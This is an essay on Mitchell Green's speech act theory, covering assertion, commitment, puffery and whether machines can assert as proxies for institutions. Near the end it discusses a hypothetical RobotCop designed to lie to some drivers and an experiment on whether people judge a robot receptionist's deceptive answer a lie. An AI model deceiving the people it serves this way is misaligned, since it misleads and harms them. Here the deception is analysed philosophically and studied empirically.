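# Mitchell Green on Assertion, Commitment and Machine Speech

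## Speech acts, force and content

Speech act theory is the part of the philosophy of language that studies what people do in speaking, such as promising, warning, apologising and asserting. Machines that produce fluent sentences raise a new question for the theory. When a machine produces the sentence "The bridge is closed", it must explain whether anyone has asserted that the bridge is closed. Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, explains speech acts by the commitments that speakers openly take on. On his account, someone who asserts that the bridge is closed becomes open to being wrong, to being accused of lying and to being asked "How do you know?". Whether the machine's sentence is an assertion therefore depends on who, if anyone, has taken on those commitments.

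Speech act theory developed in the mid-twentieth century, although the German philosopher Adolf Reinach had a theory of "social acts" by 1913. Its central text is *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people use many utterances that look like statements of fact to do something else. Someone who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" is making a promise and, according to Austin, is not also stating that she makes one.

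### The test for a speech act

A person can utter meaningful words without performing a speech act. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts*, Green imagines someone in a windowless room testing a microphone with the words "It's raining". Even if the words are true because it is raining outside, the speaker has asserted nothing. Green therefore treats "speech act" as a technical term, interchangeable with Austin's "illocutionary act". A speech act is an act that someone can perform by saying, and meaning, that she is doing so, though she can also perform it in other ways. An official can appoint a treasurer with "You are now Treasurer of the Corporation", and a threatening look can serve as a warning.

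Promising and asserting both pass the test. A person who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" and means it has promised, and a person who says "I assert that George is the culprit" and means it has made an assertion about George. Convincing fails the test because saying "I hereby convince you" is not enough to convince a listener, who must also be persuaded. Austin called the characteristic effects of speech acts, such as convincing someone, "perlocutions".

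The test includes the words "and meaning" to exclude whispering. Someone who whispers "I am whispering" is whispering, so a test that asked only about saying would count whispering as a speech act. But what she means makes no difference to whether she is whispering. She could whisper nonsense syllables, and she would not be whispering if she said "I am whispering" at full volume and meant it.

In *Assertion and Convention* (2020), Green adds two conditions. The speaker must be in the right social or epistemic position. For example, only someone with religious authority can excommunicate. The hearer must also respond in whatever way the act requires, as a bet requires someone to accept it. Green admits that some cases are borderline. Whether insulting is a speech act depends on whether a speaker can insult someone who does not feel insulted, and people disagree about that.

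Austin distinguished different acts that people loosely call "saying" something. Green explains the distinction in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. Suppose Green utters it without knowing what it means, but knows that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, which he might show by agreeing that another Swahili verb could replace the second word. He has then performed a phatic act, that is, he has uttered words as words of a language, in a way sensitive to its grammar. The words keep their ordinary meaning when he utters them, which is why a person can say something true without knowing what she has said. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, grammar would have played no part in producing the pattern, and on Green's view it would contain no words.

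If Green utters the sentence "The dog barks" knowing what it means, he performs a locutionary act, and a bystander can report that Mitch said that the dog barks. He may do this without committing himself to anything, as an actor does when delivering the line on stage. An illocutionary act also requires commitment, and the bystander can then report that Mitch claimed that the dog barks.

Saying words that are normally used to make a commitment is not enough to make one. A sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" has promised nothing, even though the wording is explicit. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts, but he takes no stand on whether they perform illocutionary ones.

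### Force and content

An employee whose boss says "You'll be more punctual in the future" may understand every word and still wonder whether it is a prediction, an order or a threat. He understands the content, which is the proposition that he will be more punctual, but not the force, which is the way the boss puts that content forward.

In 1967 the philosopher Erik Stenius compared the content of a speech act to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that normally cannot exist on its own. A functional group is the grouping of those atoms within a compound, and it accounts for some of the compound's properties. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share a radical, the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker does something with that proposition only by asking, commanding or asserting it. The force of a speech act is not another piece of its content, just as the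 grouping of the atoms is not another atom. Green adds that there must be more than one type of radical, because later work in semantics gives questions and commands their own types of content. The content of a question, for instance, can be the set of its possible complete answers.

In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, Green gives two replies to a sceptic who suggests that force is just unpronounced content, so that the boss really said "I predict you'll be more punctual". First, if the sceptic were right, a boss who made the prediction and then added "I don't mean that as a prediction" would be contradicting himself, but the addition is merely odd. Second, the suggestion leads to a regress. "I predict you'll be more punctual" itself has a content, which the boss must put forward with some force, say as an assertion. By the sceptic's reasoning,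 he really said "I assert that I predict you'll be more punctual", and so on without end. The regress is the stronger reply because it doesn't depend on intuitions about what counts as a contradiction.

Grammar gives hearers only a clue to the force of an utterance. The words "shut the door" can be a command, but they can also be part of "I intend to shut the door," which is not a command. In 1879 the logician Gottlob Frege included an assertion sign in his formal system to mark the propositions whose truth the reasoner acknowledges. Donald Davidson argued a century later that no such sign could guarantee an assertion in ordinary speech, because jokers and storytellers would at once use it to make their performances more lifelike, and actors would say it as part of their lines.

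R. M. Hare replied that a society could have a convention by which uttering a certain expression counts as performing a certain speech act, even on stage. Green doubts that this helps with assertion, which he thinks requires an intention. No convention can make it the case that a person believes something or that she intends to put a sentence forward as an assertion.

Green does, however, find an English phrase that comes close to a force indicator, "as is the case" in "If, as is the case, the globe is warming, then Antarctica will melt." A speaker who asserts an ordinary "if" sentence does not commit herself to the "if" clause. Adding "as is the case" commits her to it, provided that she asserts the whole sentence. An actor can say the line without meaning it, so the phrase cannot show whether someone is performing a speech act, but it does show something about which commitments she takes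 on when she performs one. Davidson's argument leaves room for such a device because it concerns signs that would work unconditionally.

### What it takes to mean something

If neither words nor grammar turn an utterance into an assertion, whether it is one must depend partly on speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance as distinct from what the words mean in the language. Most accounts of speaker meaning start from a 1957 article by Paul Grice, who examined cases that fall short of it. A man who secretly leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene wants the police to believe that Smith is guilty, but he does not mean that Smith is guilty, because he hides his intention. Herod openly presents Salome with the severed head of St John, wanting her to know that John is dead and to see that he wants her to know it. Grice held that Herod still does not tell her anything, since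 she can see from the head that John is dead without taking Herod's word for it.

Grice concluded that a speaker who means something must intend to produce an effect in an audience, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to help produce the effect. Philosophers call these three intentions together a reflexive communicative intention.

An example Green takes from Vlach (1981) poses a problem for the third condition. A mathematics teacher finishes a proof and announces the theorem to her class. She means and asserts the theorem, but she wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, and she would be disappointed if any of them believed it even partly because she wanted them to. The case of Joan of Arc poses a problem for the first condition. She can tell her accusers "God tells me what to do" without intending to change their minds, because she knows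 they are too prejudiced to believe her.

One defence of Grice is that such speakers are really addressing themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts*, Green answers with the example of a framed suspect who keeps maintaining her innocence to interrogators who will not listen. She already knows that she is innocent, so it is hard to see what belief she could be trying to produce in herself. Green does not regard such cases as decisive, but he takes them as a reason to look for a definition that avoids the controversy.

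Green's replacement keeps the openness in Grice's account but drops the requirement that a speaker intend to affect an audience. An agent acts overtly when she acts intentionally and also intends that intention to be open to view. Green compares three pedestrians. One jaywalks without noticing, another does it on purpose, and a third does it flagrantly, with a sashay that shows it is on purpose. Only the third acts overtly, and this holds even if the bystanders are too distracted or drunk to notice. On Green's account, to mean something is to show one's state of mind or commitments overtly. The teacher and Joan of Arc both do this. So does the author of an unsigned note reading "You're bald, Mister!", because her intention is evident even though her identity is not.

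Herod is harder to classify, because he too acts openly and Green has dropped the condition that excluded him. Perhaps the difference is that Herod displays a fact about John rather than a belief or commitment of his own, but that distinction is subtle.

Overtness explains why some deliberate deceptions are not lies. Bernard Williams proposed that a person asserts something if she utters a sentence with that meaning and intends her hearer to think she believes it. Green imagines rehearsing the part of Big Jule in *Guys and Dolls*, who worries aloud that people in Chicago will hear he went to a prayer meeting. An eavesdropper in the closet does not know about the play, and Green, out of spite, wants the eavesdropper to think Green is speaking for himself. Green meets Williams's condition but has only made as if to assert, because he conceals the intention on which the trick depends.

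### Convention or intention

Everyone in this debate agrees that words have their meanings by convention. Austin went further and held that every speech act rests on a convention of its own, an "accepted conventional procedure having a certain conventional effect". His student John Searle compared performing a speech act to marking an X on a ballot paper, which counts as a vote only because rules make it one, though he allowed for exceptions.

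P. F. Strawson objected in 1964 that this fits marrying and declaring war much better than it fits entreating someone. People can entreat by kneeling and raising their arms in the approved manner, but they can also entreat without following any procedure, just as they can fall in love without following a medieval romance. In Strawson's view, a speaker usually makes an utterance a prediction rather than a command by showing plainly that they intend others to take it as a prediction.

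Green agrees with Strawson that assertion needs no convention beyond those that give words their meaning. He counts a pattern of behaviour as conventional only if it is to some degree arbitrary, as driving on the right is. He argues that the practice of asserting serves to pass on information reliably, and that the features that suit it to this purpose are not arbitrary. For example, believing what a reliable speaker asserts serves this purpose in a way that scratching one's left earlobe in response would not.

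Robert Stainton has defended a subtler link between assertion and convention. He holds that assertion proper arose only when languages acquired the declarative mood, the grammatical form of "The bridge is closed". He also ties assertion to the possibility of lying. Green replies with an invented language, Phrasish, whose speakers have no complete sentences and speak only in phrases. In his example, a horse has got loose, and a speaker who watched it canter into the woods tells the searchers "Behind the barn". She has lied, so by Stainton's own criterion she has made an assertion, although her language has no declarative mood. Mark Jary, discussing a similar imagined language, objects that phrases regularly used in this way would thereby become declarative. Green doubts this, and adds that if the change were inevitable it would not be arbitrary, so the declarative mood would not be a convention.

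Intending to perform a speech act is not enough to perform it, even if the hearer recognises the intention. Searle once claimed that, under certain conditions, a speaker has told a hearer something as soon as the hearer recognises that the speaker is trying to tell him something, and what it is. Green's counterexample is a man working up the courage to propose marriage to Sidney. Sidney sees his embarrassment and his hand fumbling in a pocket for the ring, and knows exactly what he is trying to ask, but he has not yet asked it. Similarly, a dying uncle whose whole family knows that he is trying to leave his nephew a fortune leaves him nothing if he dies before getting the words out.

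Both men lack a commitment that others can hold them to, and neither acquires one merely by intending to, even when the intention is common knowledge. Green makes a possible exception for a person with locked-in syndrome, who is completely paralysed and may be able to manage only the mental effort of trying to speak. He suggests that if a brain scan revealed that effort, others might be justified in treating her as having performed the speech act.

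## What a speaker undertakes in asserting

Someone who asserts that the bridge is closed takes on a commitment that others can hold her to. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green divides this commitment into three parts. Liability means that she is right if the bridge is closed and wrong if it is open. Frankness, Green's word for sincerity, requires her to believe that it is closed. Fidelity means that she should afterwards be ready to give reasons if challenged, to act as if the bridge is closed, and to let others rely on her claim in their own reasoning.

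A liar violates frankness but still makes an assertion, so the three parts describe what an asserter is answerable for, even if she falls short of them. Green leaves open exactly what fidelity demands. He thinks assertion developed through cultural evolution and would not be surprised if its rules were too rough to settle every case.

### The assertive family

Green uses the three parts to compare assertion with five other acts.

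| Act | Liability | Frankness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Believing the content | Giving strong justification if challenged |
| Conjecture | Yes | Having some reason to think the content true, and perhaps intending to look into it | Giving some justification if challenged, and being ready to find out whether the content is true |
| Presumption | Yes | Intending to treat the content as true | Treating the content as true |
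| Educated guess | Yes | Having some reason to think the content true | Giving some justification if challenged |
| Sheer guess | Yes | No requirement | No requirement |
| Supposition | No | Intending to explore what follows from the content | Reasoning with the content to see what follows |

Assertion, conjecture, presumption and educated guess involve all three parts, and Green calls them the assertive family. He excludes sheer guesses, which involve only liability, and suppositions, which involve only the other two parts. For example, a detective who says "Suppose the butler did it" has not made a mistake if the butler is innocent.

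The frankness requirement for assertion is open to dispute. Sanford Goldberg has argued that a philosopher defending a position can properly assert it without believing it. Green is inclined to call such claims conjectures, but he says he could loosen the requirement if he is wrong about that.

Suppose an astronomer says that the centre of the Milky Way holds a black hole. She is right if there is a black hole there and wrong if there isn't, whether she is asserting this, conjecturing it or guessing it. But how a colleague may respond depends on which she is doing. Green explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if she asserted it, the colleague may ask "How do you know?", and she must retract the claim if she cannot answer adequately. If she conjectured it, that question is out of place because she never claimed to know, but the colleague may still ask for some reason. If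 she guessed, he cannot demand a reason at all.

A person who has made a claim can retract it as well as apologise for it, and once she retracts it she no longer has to answer for it. A person who has thrown a punch can only apologise. The astronomer might withdraw her assertion and put forward the same proposition as a conjecture. Green states the duty to retract only for assertion, though one would naturally expect a conjecturer who can offer no reason at all to retreat to a guess. A guesser has nothing to defend, so a challenge to her grounds cannot force her to retract.

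### Commitments beyond what is said

Suppose the astronomer asserts that the Milky Way's centre holds a black hole, and also that if it does, so does the centre of the Andromeda galaxy. She is committed to the claim that Andromeda's centre holds a black hole, and a colleague who points this out may then ask how she knows it. But she has not asserted it, because if people asserted everything that followed from their assertions, anyone who asserted one thing would have asserted infinitely many.

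Now suppose she asserts the claim about the Milky Way but only conjectures the "if" sentence. She is still committed to the conclusion about Andromeda, but only as a conjecture, so her colleague can ask for some reason but not for proof that she knows it. Her illocutionary commitment, the particular way she is bound to a content, depends on the force of her earlier speech acts as well as their content.

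Green argues that a person can be committed to something without having asserted it, because nobody asserts anything inadvertently. Someone who clicks a "pay now" button by accident may have committed herself to paying, but she has not promised to pay. Similarly, a speaker can be committed to consequences of her claims that she has never noticed.

An argument is valid in the ordinary sense if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Green defines illocutionary validity by asking instead what a speaker is committed to. An inference is illocutionarily valid if anyone who is committed to the premises in certain ways is also committed to the conclusion in a certain way. In symbols, let A₁ to Aₙ be the premises and B the conclusion, and let each Δ stand for a mode of commitment, such as assertion or conjecture. Then:

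The sequence ⟨Δ₁A₁, …, ΔₙAₙ, ΔB⟩ is illocutionarily valid if and only if every speaker who is committed to each Aᵢ under mode Δᵢ is also committed to B under mode Δ.

With P for the claim about the Milky Way and Q for the claim about Andromeda, the sequence ⟨assertion: P, conjecture: if P then Q, conjecture: Q⟩ is valid, but replacing the last item with "assertion: Q" makes it invalid.

This notion helps with a puzzle about sentences like "I assert that it is sunny". Taken literally, the sentence is about the speaker and could be true on a rainy day. Yet a speaker who knows it is raining cannot escape the charge of lying by replying that she was only talking about herself. Green's solution is that anyone committed to "I assert that it is sunny" as an assertion is also committed to "It is sunny" as an assertion, even though the first sentence does not logically entail the second. Someone who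 merely supposes, for the sake of argument, that she asserts it is sunny has no such commitment.

### Commitment or belief

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green says that "one way of asserting" something, "it seems", is to make this commitment overt, but he does not claim that asserting is the same thing as taking on the commitment. He holds that overtly displaying the commitment characteristic of a speech act is enough to perform it, but leaves open whether every speech act requires this. In *Assertion and Convention*, he sets out two accounts of assertion, one based on commitment and one on belief, and declines to choose between them. He argues there that assertion needs no special convention, which he thinks follows from either account.

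On the belief account, to assert something is to express a belief overtly. The Big Jule rehearsal is therefore not an assertion, because Green hides his intention from the eavesdropper. The account doesn't require an intention to persuade an audience, so Joan of Arc's defiant reply to her accusers can still count as an assertion.

Green argues that the belief account can explain all three parts of the commitment. If a person believes something, she is either right or wrong about it. She expresses a belief frankly only if she has it, and if she is rational, she will be inclined to give reasons for it when challenged. The last step is the weakest, because being inclined to give reasons is not the same as being obliged to. A liar lacks the belief that would produce the inclination, but she owes her hearers an answer as much as any other speaker does.

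John MacFarlane has objected that people also express beliefs by implying things. Green's answer depends on whether they do so overtly. When someone asks Georgina where the cyclotron is and she answers "Somewhere in the south of town", she may reveal that she doesn't know exactly where it is without overtly expressing that belief. A referee who damns a candidate with faint praise, however, overtly expresses the belief that the candidate is mediocre. Green accepts that the referee has told the readers this and therefore asserted it.

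John Searle described assertion as an undertaking to the effect that something is so, but this also fits conjectures and perhaps even private judgments. In Green's version of the commitment account, to assert something is to overtly undertake the commitment in the assertion row of the table. The definition is not circular, because that row describes the commitment without using the notion of assertion. It also covers liars, who overtly take on the commitment even though they lack the belief.

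Both accounts can handle another of Green's examples, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Green imagines that he has witnessed a crime and that the authorities gather their suspects in an office on a pretext. He spots the culprit and secretly hands an official a slip of paper that reads "Mr. Pink". This makes his belief plain to the official. He is also wrong if someone else did it, a liar if he does not believe that Mr. Pink did it, and responsible for defending the accusation. The commitment account still has the advantage on fidelity, because it includes the obligation to give reasons instead of trying to derive it from belief.

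### Being right or wrong without asserting

Liability on its own does not require a speaker to undertake anything. A clock stopped at three is right at three o'clock and wrong at other times. *On the Genealogy and Potential Abuse of Assertoric Norms* (Green, 2023) also describes a mutant tree frog with the bright colours of its poisonous relatives but no poison. The colours evolved to convey that the frog is toxic, so they are incorrect in its case, although the frog has not claimed anything. Green's general principle is that anything whose function is to convey information is correct if the information is true and incorrect if it is not. That function may come from natural selection, cultural evolution or someone's intentions.

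Green applies the principle to Vervish, an imagined signalling system loosely based on the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervish has four nouns for predators (one for leopards, one for snakes and two for raptors) and four predicates, meaning large, small, near and far, which together form sixteen sentences. "Hb", for example, is true if and only if there is a leopard nearby. A primate that utters "Hb" to convey this information can be right or wrong, but Green does not count the utterance as an assertion. Nothing requires the primate to believe what it signals or to defend it.

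Green calls this kind of utterance an "ursertion". He suggests that a group would benefit from tracking which members made accurate calls and rewarding them with, say, a better place in the feeding order. Callers would then benefit from signalling only what they believed, and the group might come to expect this of them. The result would be "semisertion", which involves liability and frankness but not fidelity. If speakers later began to ask one another for reasons, they would arrive at something like modern assertion. This history is speculative, and Green hopes that archaeologists or computer modellers will test it.

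The closest modern counterpart to semisertion is giving an opinion, and Green thinks public figures can exploit the difference between giving an opinion and asserting. For example, a politician might give only his opinion, but with a confident tone and solemn expression that let the audience think he is asserting it, even though he is not prepared to justify it. If the audience trusts him, they will treat the claim as established, when they should conclude only that he holds that opinion. Green calls this "puffery", after the pufferfish, which inflates itself to look bigger to predators.

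Green compares puffery to "tonk", a logical word that the philosopher A. N. Prior invented in 1960. The rules for "tonk" allow someone to infer "A tonk B" from A, and then B from "A tonk B", so anyone who has established one thing can establish anything. Similarly, the puffer makes a claim under the undemanding rules for opinions, and his audience uses it under the stricter rules for assertions. Green proposes making politicians answer questions from the public, so that they have to justify a claim or admit that it was only an opinion.

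Green argues that the puffer is not lying, since he may believe what he says, but that he has not made an assertion either. His utterance is what Austin called a "misfire", an attempted speech act that fails, although the audience treats it as successful. Some philosophers would reply that the audience's understanding makes it an assertion, and Green answers that its force depends mainly on what the speaker intends. But the puffer knows how his audience understands him and encourages that understanding. Green also accepts that someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to go has still made a promise. It is not obvious why someone who invites others to treat his words as an assertion, without intending to defend them, has not made one.

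### Penalties and reasons

Other philosophers had explained assertion in terms of commitment before Green. Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two such accounts. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce started from the affidavit, a sworn statement whose maker can be punished if it is false. He thought that every assertion carries a similar risk, though usually only to the speaker's reputation. Robert Brandom instead explains assertion by its role in giving and asking for reasons. On his account, a speaker who asserts something must answer appropriate challenges or retract. She also allows others to repeat her claim and to refer anyone who challenges them back to her.

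Shapiro prefers Brandom's approach because the risk of a penalty does not create a duty to give reasons. Suppose a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. If someone produces an apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the detective has to rebut it to avoid eating his hat. But if someone merely asks for evidence of Smith's guilt, he can reply "Just wait and you'll see." Explaining the penalties by the duty is easier, since a speaker who ought to answer challenges but doesn't can expect to lose credibility.

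As Shapiro notes, Green uses "liability" in a different sense, to mean being correct or incorrect whether or not anyone imposes a penalty. The stopped clock shows that liability in this sense creates no duty to give reasons either. Green instead makes that duty part of fidelity, which also includes letting others rely on the claim, so his account contains both features that Brandom considers essential. The drawback is that he lists three requirements, whereas Peirce and Brandom each try to explain assertion by one basic idea. His evolutionary story partly explains why the three belong together, since each would help make speakers more reliable.

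Brandom's approach adds to the doubts about puffery. Suppose an employee tells a colleague that redundancies are coming but refuses to say more. On Brandom's view, he has made an assertion and is still responsible for justifying it, even though he openly disowns that responsibility. If openly refusing to give reasons does not cancel an assertion, it is hard to see how a politician's private unwillingness to give them could.

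### Whether commitment is enough

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili distinguishes two parts of the commitment involved in asserting. A speaker is accountable if others may criticise her when her claim is false. Even a prank caller whom nobody will ever trace is accountable in this sense. A speaker has discursive responsibility if she must show that her claim is true when someone legitimately challenges it. A gossip who says "I bet" two absent colleagues are having an affair, knowing that they are away for other reasons, is accountable but does not have to prove the claim. A debater who agrees to argue that people should eat children must defend her claims, but nobody may blame her if they are false.

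Assertion involves both parts, but Marsili argues that a speaker can have both without asserting anything. For example, she may be committed to something because it follows from her earlier assertions. Green's requirement of overtness excludes this case, since the astronomer never overtly took on a commitment to the claim about Andromeda. Green and Marsili do disagree about implied claims. Green counts the referee's faint praise as an assertion, but Marsili does not, because she requires the speaker to utter words whose content is the proposition asserted. Marsili suspects that disputes about whether people can assert things indirectly are mostly about terminology.

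Peter Pagin gives a more difficult case, in which someone says "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." She has agreed to defend the proposition and to accept criticism if it is false, but she does not quite seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed. She could add "Socrates did exist" without contradicting herself. Marsili therefore also requires the speaker to present the proposition as true, which means performing an act that is correct only if the world is as the proposition describes it.

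The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* raises two problems for defining assertion as presenting something as true. Guesses and conjectures also present something as true in some sense, and the definition may be circular if the relevant kind of presenting is just asserting. Neither problem seems serious for Marsili, who excludes guesses and conjectures with the commitment requirement and explains "presenting as true" in terms of correctness.

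Green's best reply to Pagin's case is that his notion of commitment already includes what Marsili adds. Pagin's speaker has agreed to accept blame if Socrates existed, but this does not make her wrong about Socrates. She has taken on something like Peirce's penalties without taking on liability in Green's sense. She could not acquire that liability by announcing it either, because someone who says "I hereby become right or wrong about whether Socrates existed" has not taken a position on the question.

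Shapiro suggests another reply, which Green could also use. Suppose a spokesperson signs a contract to defend a client against a rumour, and the contract says that readers may cite it as their justification for calling the rumour false. Shapiro doubts that this clause would entitle them to do so. If it would not, Pagin's speaker may also fail to entitle others to rely on her, and so lack part of an asserter's commitment.

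The reply based on liability means that commitment in Green's account is not purely social, because whether a speaker is right about Socrates does not depend on what anyone else may demand of them. Green has accepted a similar conclusion. Marsili and Green (2021), in *Assertion*, argue that Pagin's test is unreliable because it produces too many counterexamples, but agree that social effects alone cannot define assertion. They hold that assertion has a social part, committing the speaker to a proposition, and a non-social part, presenting that proposition as true.

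## Machines that speak on someone's behalf

It is hard to see how a machine could itself take on an asserter's commitments, but it might speak for a person or organisation that can take them on. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that some possible machines could perform speech acts in this way.

### From signals to objectives

A signal is anything whose function is to convey information, and machines such as odometers and doorbells produce signals. Some machines signal with sentences, which Green and Michel call verbal signalling. They give a sufficient condition for it. If a system's designers built it to convey the information its sentences encode, then it verbally signals the information encoded by any indicative sentence it produces. A car park display that reads "The car park is full" meets this condition, even when it is wrong.

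Verbal signalling doesn't require a mind, and it falls well short of assertion. On Strawson's view, asserting usually requires a reflexive communicative intention, and many people hesitate to attribute any intentions to machines, let alone such complicated ones.

Green and Michel therefore follow D. M. Armstrong, who argued in 1971 that speech acts require only objectives rather than intentions. A person can have an objective with little confidence that she will achieve it, whereas intending to do something seems to require more confidence. Green and Michel add that some intentions, such as those a person forms long before acting, seem closely connected to conscious imagery and inner speech, while the word "objective" does not suggest consciousness.

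An objective is still more than a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, because it keeps adjusting its behaviour until it reaches a certain result, but people can explain what it does without supposing that it represents that result. To say when a machine has objectives, Green and Michel start with beliefs. They think it is reasonable to call a machine's representation a belief if it meets four conditions:

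1. The representation has the form of a proposition, such as "The marble is in the bowl".
2. The system treats the representation as corresponding to how the world is.
3. The system is complex and perceptive enough to have the relevant concepts, so that it can tell marbles from dice, for example.
4. The system can draw inferences, such as that the marble is not in the cup.

The conditions for an objective are similar, except that the representation may be an instruction, such as "Put the marble in the bowl", and the system treats it as describing how the world is to be changed. Neither set of conditions mentions feelings or experiences, and Green and Michel see no reason why a machine could not have beliefs and objectives without them. If such a machine could see, its vision would resemble blindsight, in which people respond to things that they have no experience of seeing.

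### Speaking by proxy

A proxy speaks on behalf of someone else, the principal. A speaker who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station is not approving anything herself, and she may even have voted against it. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains that this works because the principal has authorised her and the audience accepts the arrangement. Her words then commit the principal much as the principal's own words would. The principal may be asleep, or even dead, when she speaks, and she does not have to believe what she says. If a president knowingly has a spokesman pass on a falsehood, it is the president who has lied.

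Green and Michel's main example is a letter from a tax collector in Missouri. According to the letter, a taxpayer owed $1,432 and paid $1,234, and the remaining $198 will grow by 10% if she misses the deadline. The state's tax rules already committed it to demanding the full amount, but in Green and Michel's view, the state had not made that demand until the tax collector turned the commitment into a speech act.

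They argue that the letter records assertions, a warning and a request, even though its author need not have had a reflexive communicative intention. They point out that the taxpayer will feel that someone is telling her she has underpaid. The author could also lie to her by changing the figures.

Such a letter still has to be overt in some way, or it would be no different from the handkerchief that Grice's schemer plants at a crime scene. Green and Michel suggest that the institution makes the difference, because the letter's author openly invokes the tax department and its powers, while the schemer acts in secret.

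### Traffic I and RobotCop

Green and Michel then replace the official with Traffic I, an imagined system that uses roadside cameras to catch speeding drivers and automatically sends them letters. One letter informs a driver that she was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80, and that she must pay the municipality €50. Traffic I verbally signals that she owes the money. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this, because it has goals but lacks the mental representations that objectives require.

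RobotCop is a more sophisticated successor. It patrols the hard shoulder, follows the traffic and the weather forecast, and uses ten years of records to predict accidents. When it stops a speeding driver, it can ask about the circumstances and then give a warning or a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel say it meets their conditions for belief. Its behaviour at work is about as sophisticated as a human officer's, which people explain by beliefs and desires, so Green and Michel think it legitimate to explain RobotCop's the same way.

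Their argument has three lines:

1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal falls within the principal's illocutionary commitments.
2. Any machine that does this performs a speech act, by producing sentences with communicative objectives but without reflexive ones.
3. Therefore, some machines perform speech acts in this way.

"Some machines" here means machines that are technologically possible, whether or not anyone has built them. The argument gives only sufficient conditions, so a machine that doesn't meet them might still perform speech acts in another way. Green and Michel doubt that their approach extends to apologies and expressions of sympathy, which are sincere only if the speaker has certain feelings.

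Green and Michel support the first premise with Traffic I and the second with RobotCop, but they do not discuss that Traffic I is a counterexample to the second premise. Traffic I acts as a proxy for the municipality and stays within its commitments, so the second premise implies that it performs speech acts with communicative objectives. Yet Green and Michel deny that it has objectives.

The simplest repair is to restrict the second premise to machines with beliefs and objectives, and to use RobotCop to support the first premise as well. The argument remains valid, and the repair also explains why Green and Michel limit their conclusion to possible machines. If Traffic I were enough, they could have drawn a conclusion about ordinary software.

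But the repair needs a reason why a proxy must have beliefs and objectives, and Green and Michel's evidence about the Missouri letter does not give one. A driver who opens a letter from Traffic I will also feel that someone is telling her she owes money, and the municipality could rig the cameras to deceive her. Her letter is as open about its origin as the Missouri letter, since it includes the municipality's name and a notice that a machine generated it.

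Ludwig's account suggests a reason, since he holds that someone can be a spokesperson only by acting intentionally. On this view, Traffic I would not be a proxy. The municipality could still make its letters binding, much as a community treats certain pieces of paper as money. The letter would then commit the municipality to the claim that the driver owes €50, although nobody had asserted it.

The appeal to institutions also does not fully settle the question about overtness. An institution can make it obvious whose commitments a machine expresses, but on Green's definition an overt act also requires an agent who intends her intention to be open to view. RobotCop has no such intention. The officials who put it on the road intend the public to see that it speaks for them, but they do not know in advance what it will say to each driver. Green and Michel's account works only if this general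 intention is enough to make each of the machine's statements overt.

### Cheap deputies and lying robots

A sceptic might object that RobotCop succeeds too easily, because an institution can authorise almost anything to perform a conventional act. Green and Michel reply that warning and asserting do not depend on special conventions, and that RobotCop can do both. But the sceptic doubts that second claim. The repaired premise gives a better answer, since an institution can authorise a parking meter but cannot give it beliefs by doing so.

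Another objection is that machines cannot assert because anything that can assert can also lie, lying is immoral, and nobody can morally assess a machine. Green and Michel answer that the moral rule against lying regulates assertion but is not part of what assertion is, just as there could be traffic without traffic laws. A community could assert things and discourage lying without treating lying as a moral matter. They add that if the critic means only that all actual lies are immoral, RobotCop is no counterexample because it does not exist, though this second reply would fail as soon as someone built one.

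Green and Michel think that RobotCop's designers could even make it lie. In their example, when drivers dispute its accusation, RobotCop insists to a quarter of them that its radar caught them speeding, whether or not it believes this. They take this as further evidence that RobotCop can assert.

However, lies by proxies raise a question about the first premise. Green and Michel say that a tax collector who invents a debt lies on behalf of the state of Missouri, but the state is not committed to demanding money that a taxpayer doesn't owe. If a proxy can express only commitments that its principal already has, the argument doesn't cover the tax collector. To include him, Green and Michel must allow a proxy to create new commitments for its principal while doing its assigned job.

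In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether ordinary people think robots can lie. In an online experiment, 333 participants in the United States read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either a human or an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his answer is accidentally true.

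When Ken's statement was false, 92% of participants said the human had lied, and 92% said the same of the robot. When it was accidentally true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the two about equally. However, when the statement was accidentally true, they were significantly more likely to say that the human had intended to deceive the guest than that the robot had.

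Participants read that Ken "knows" and "thinks" certain things, and that the robot could make its own decisions. The results therefore suggest that people will call a robot a liar if they are told it has beliefs. Whether any robot has beliefs is a separate question. The experiment also predates the widespread use of chatbots, which may have changed how people judge machines.

Kneer called for replications with other scenarios and methods. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), a related later study, compared different kinds of robot deception, so it is not a replication. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, its 498 participants disapproved most of robots that concealed an ability.

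### Speech actants and quasi-assertion

The idea that machines speak as proxies comes from Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). Nickel uses the term "speech actant" for anything, human or not, that originates linguistic messages. A speech actant must contribute to the content and force of its messages through its own inferences and use of language, and it must actively deliver them. It must usually be sensitive to whether they are appropriate (for example, relevant) and to the evidence for what it presents as true. Finally, it must be possible for its messages to be insincere.

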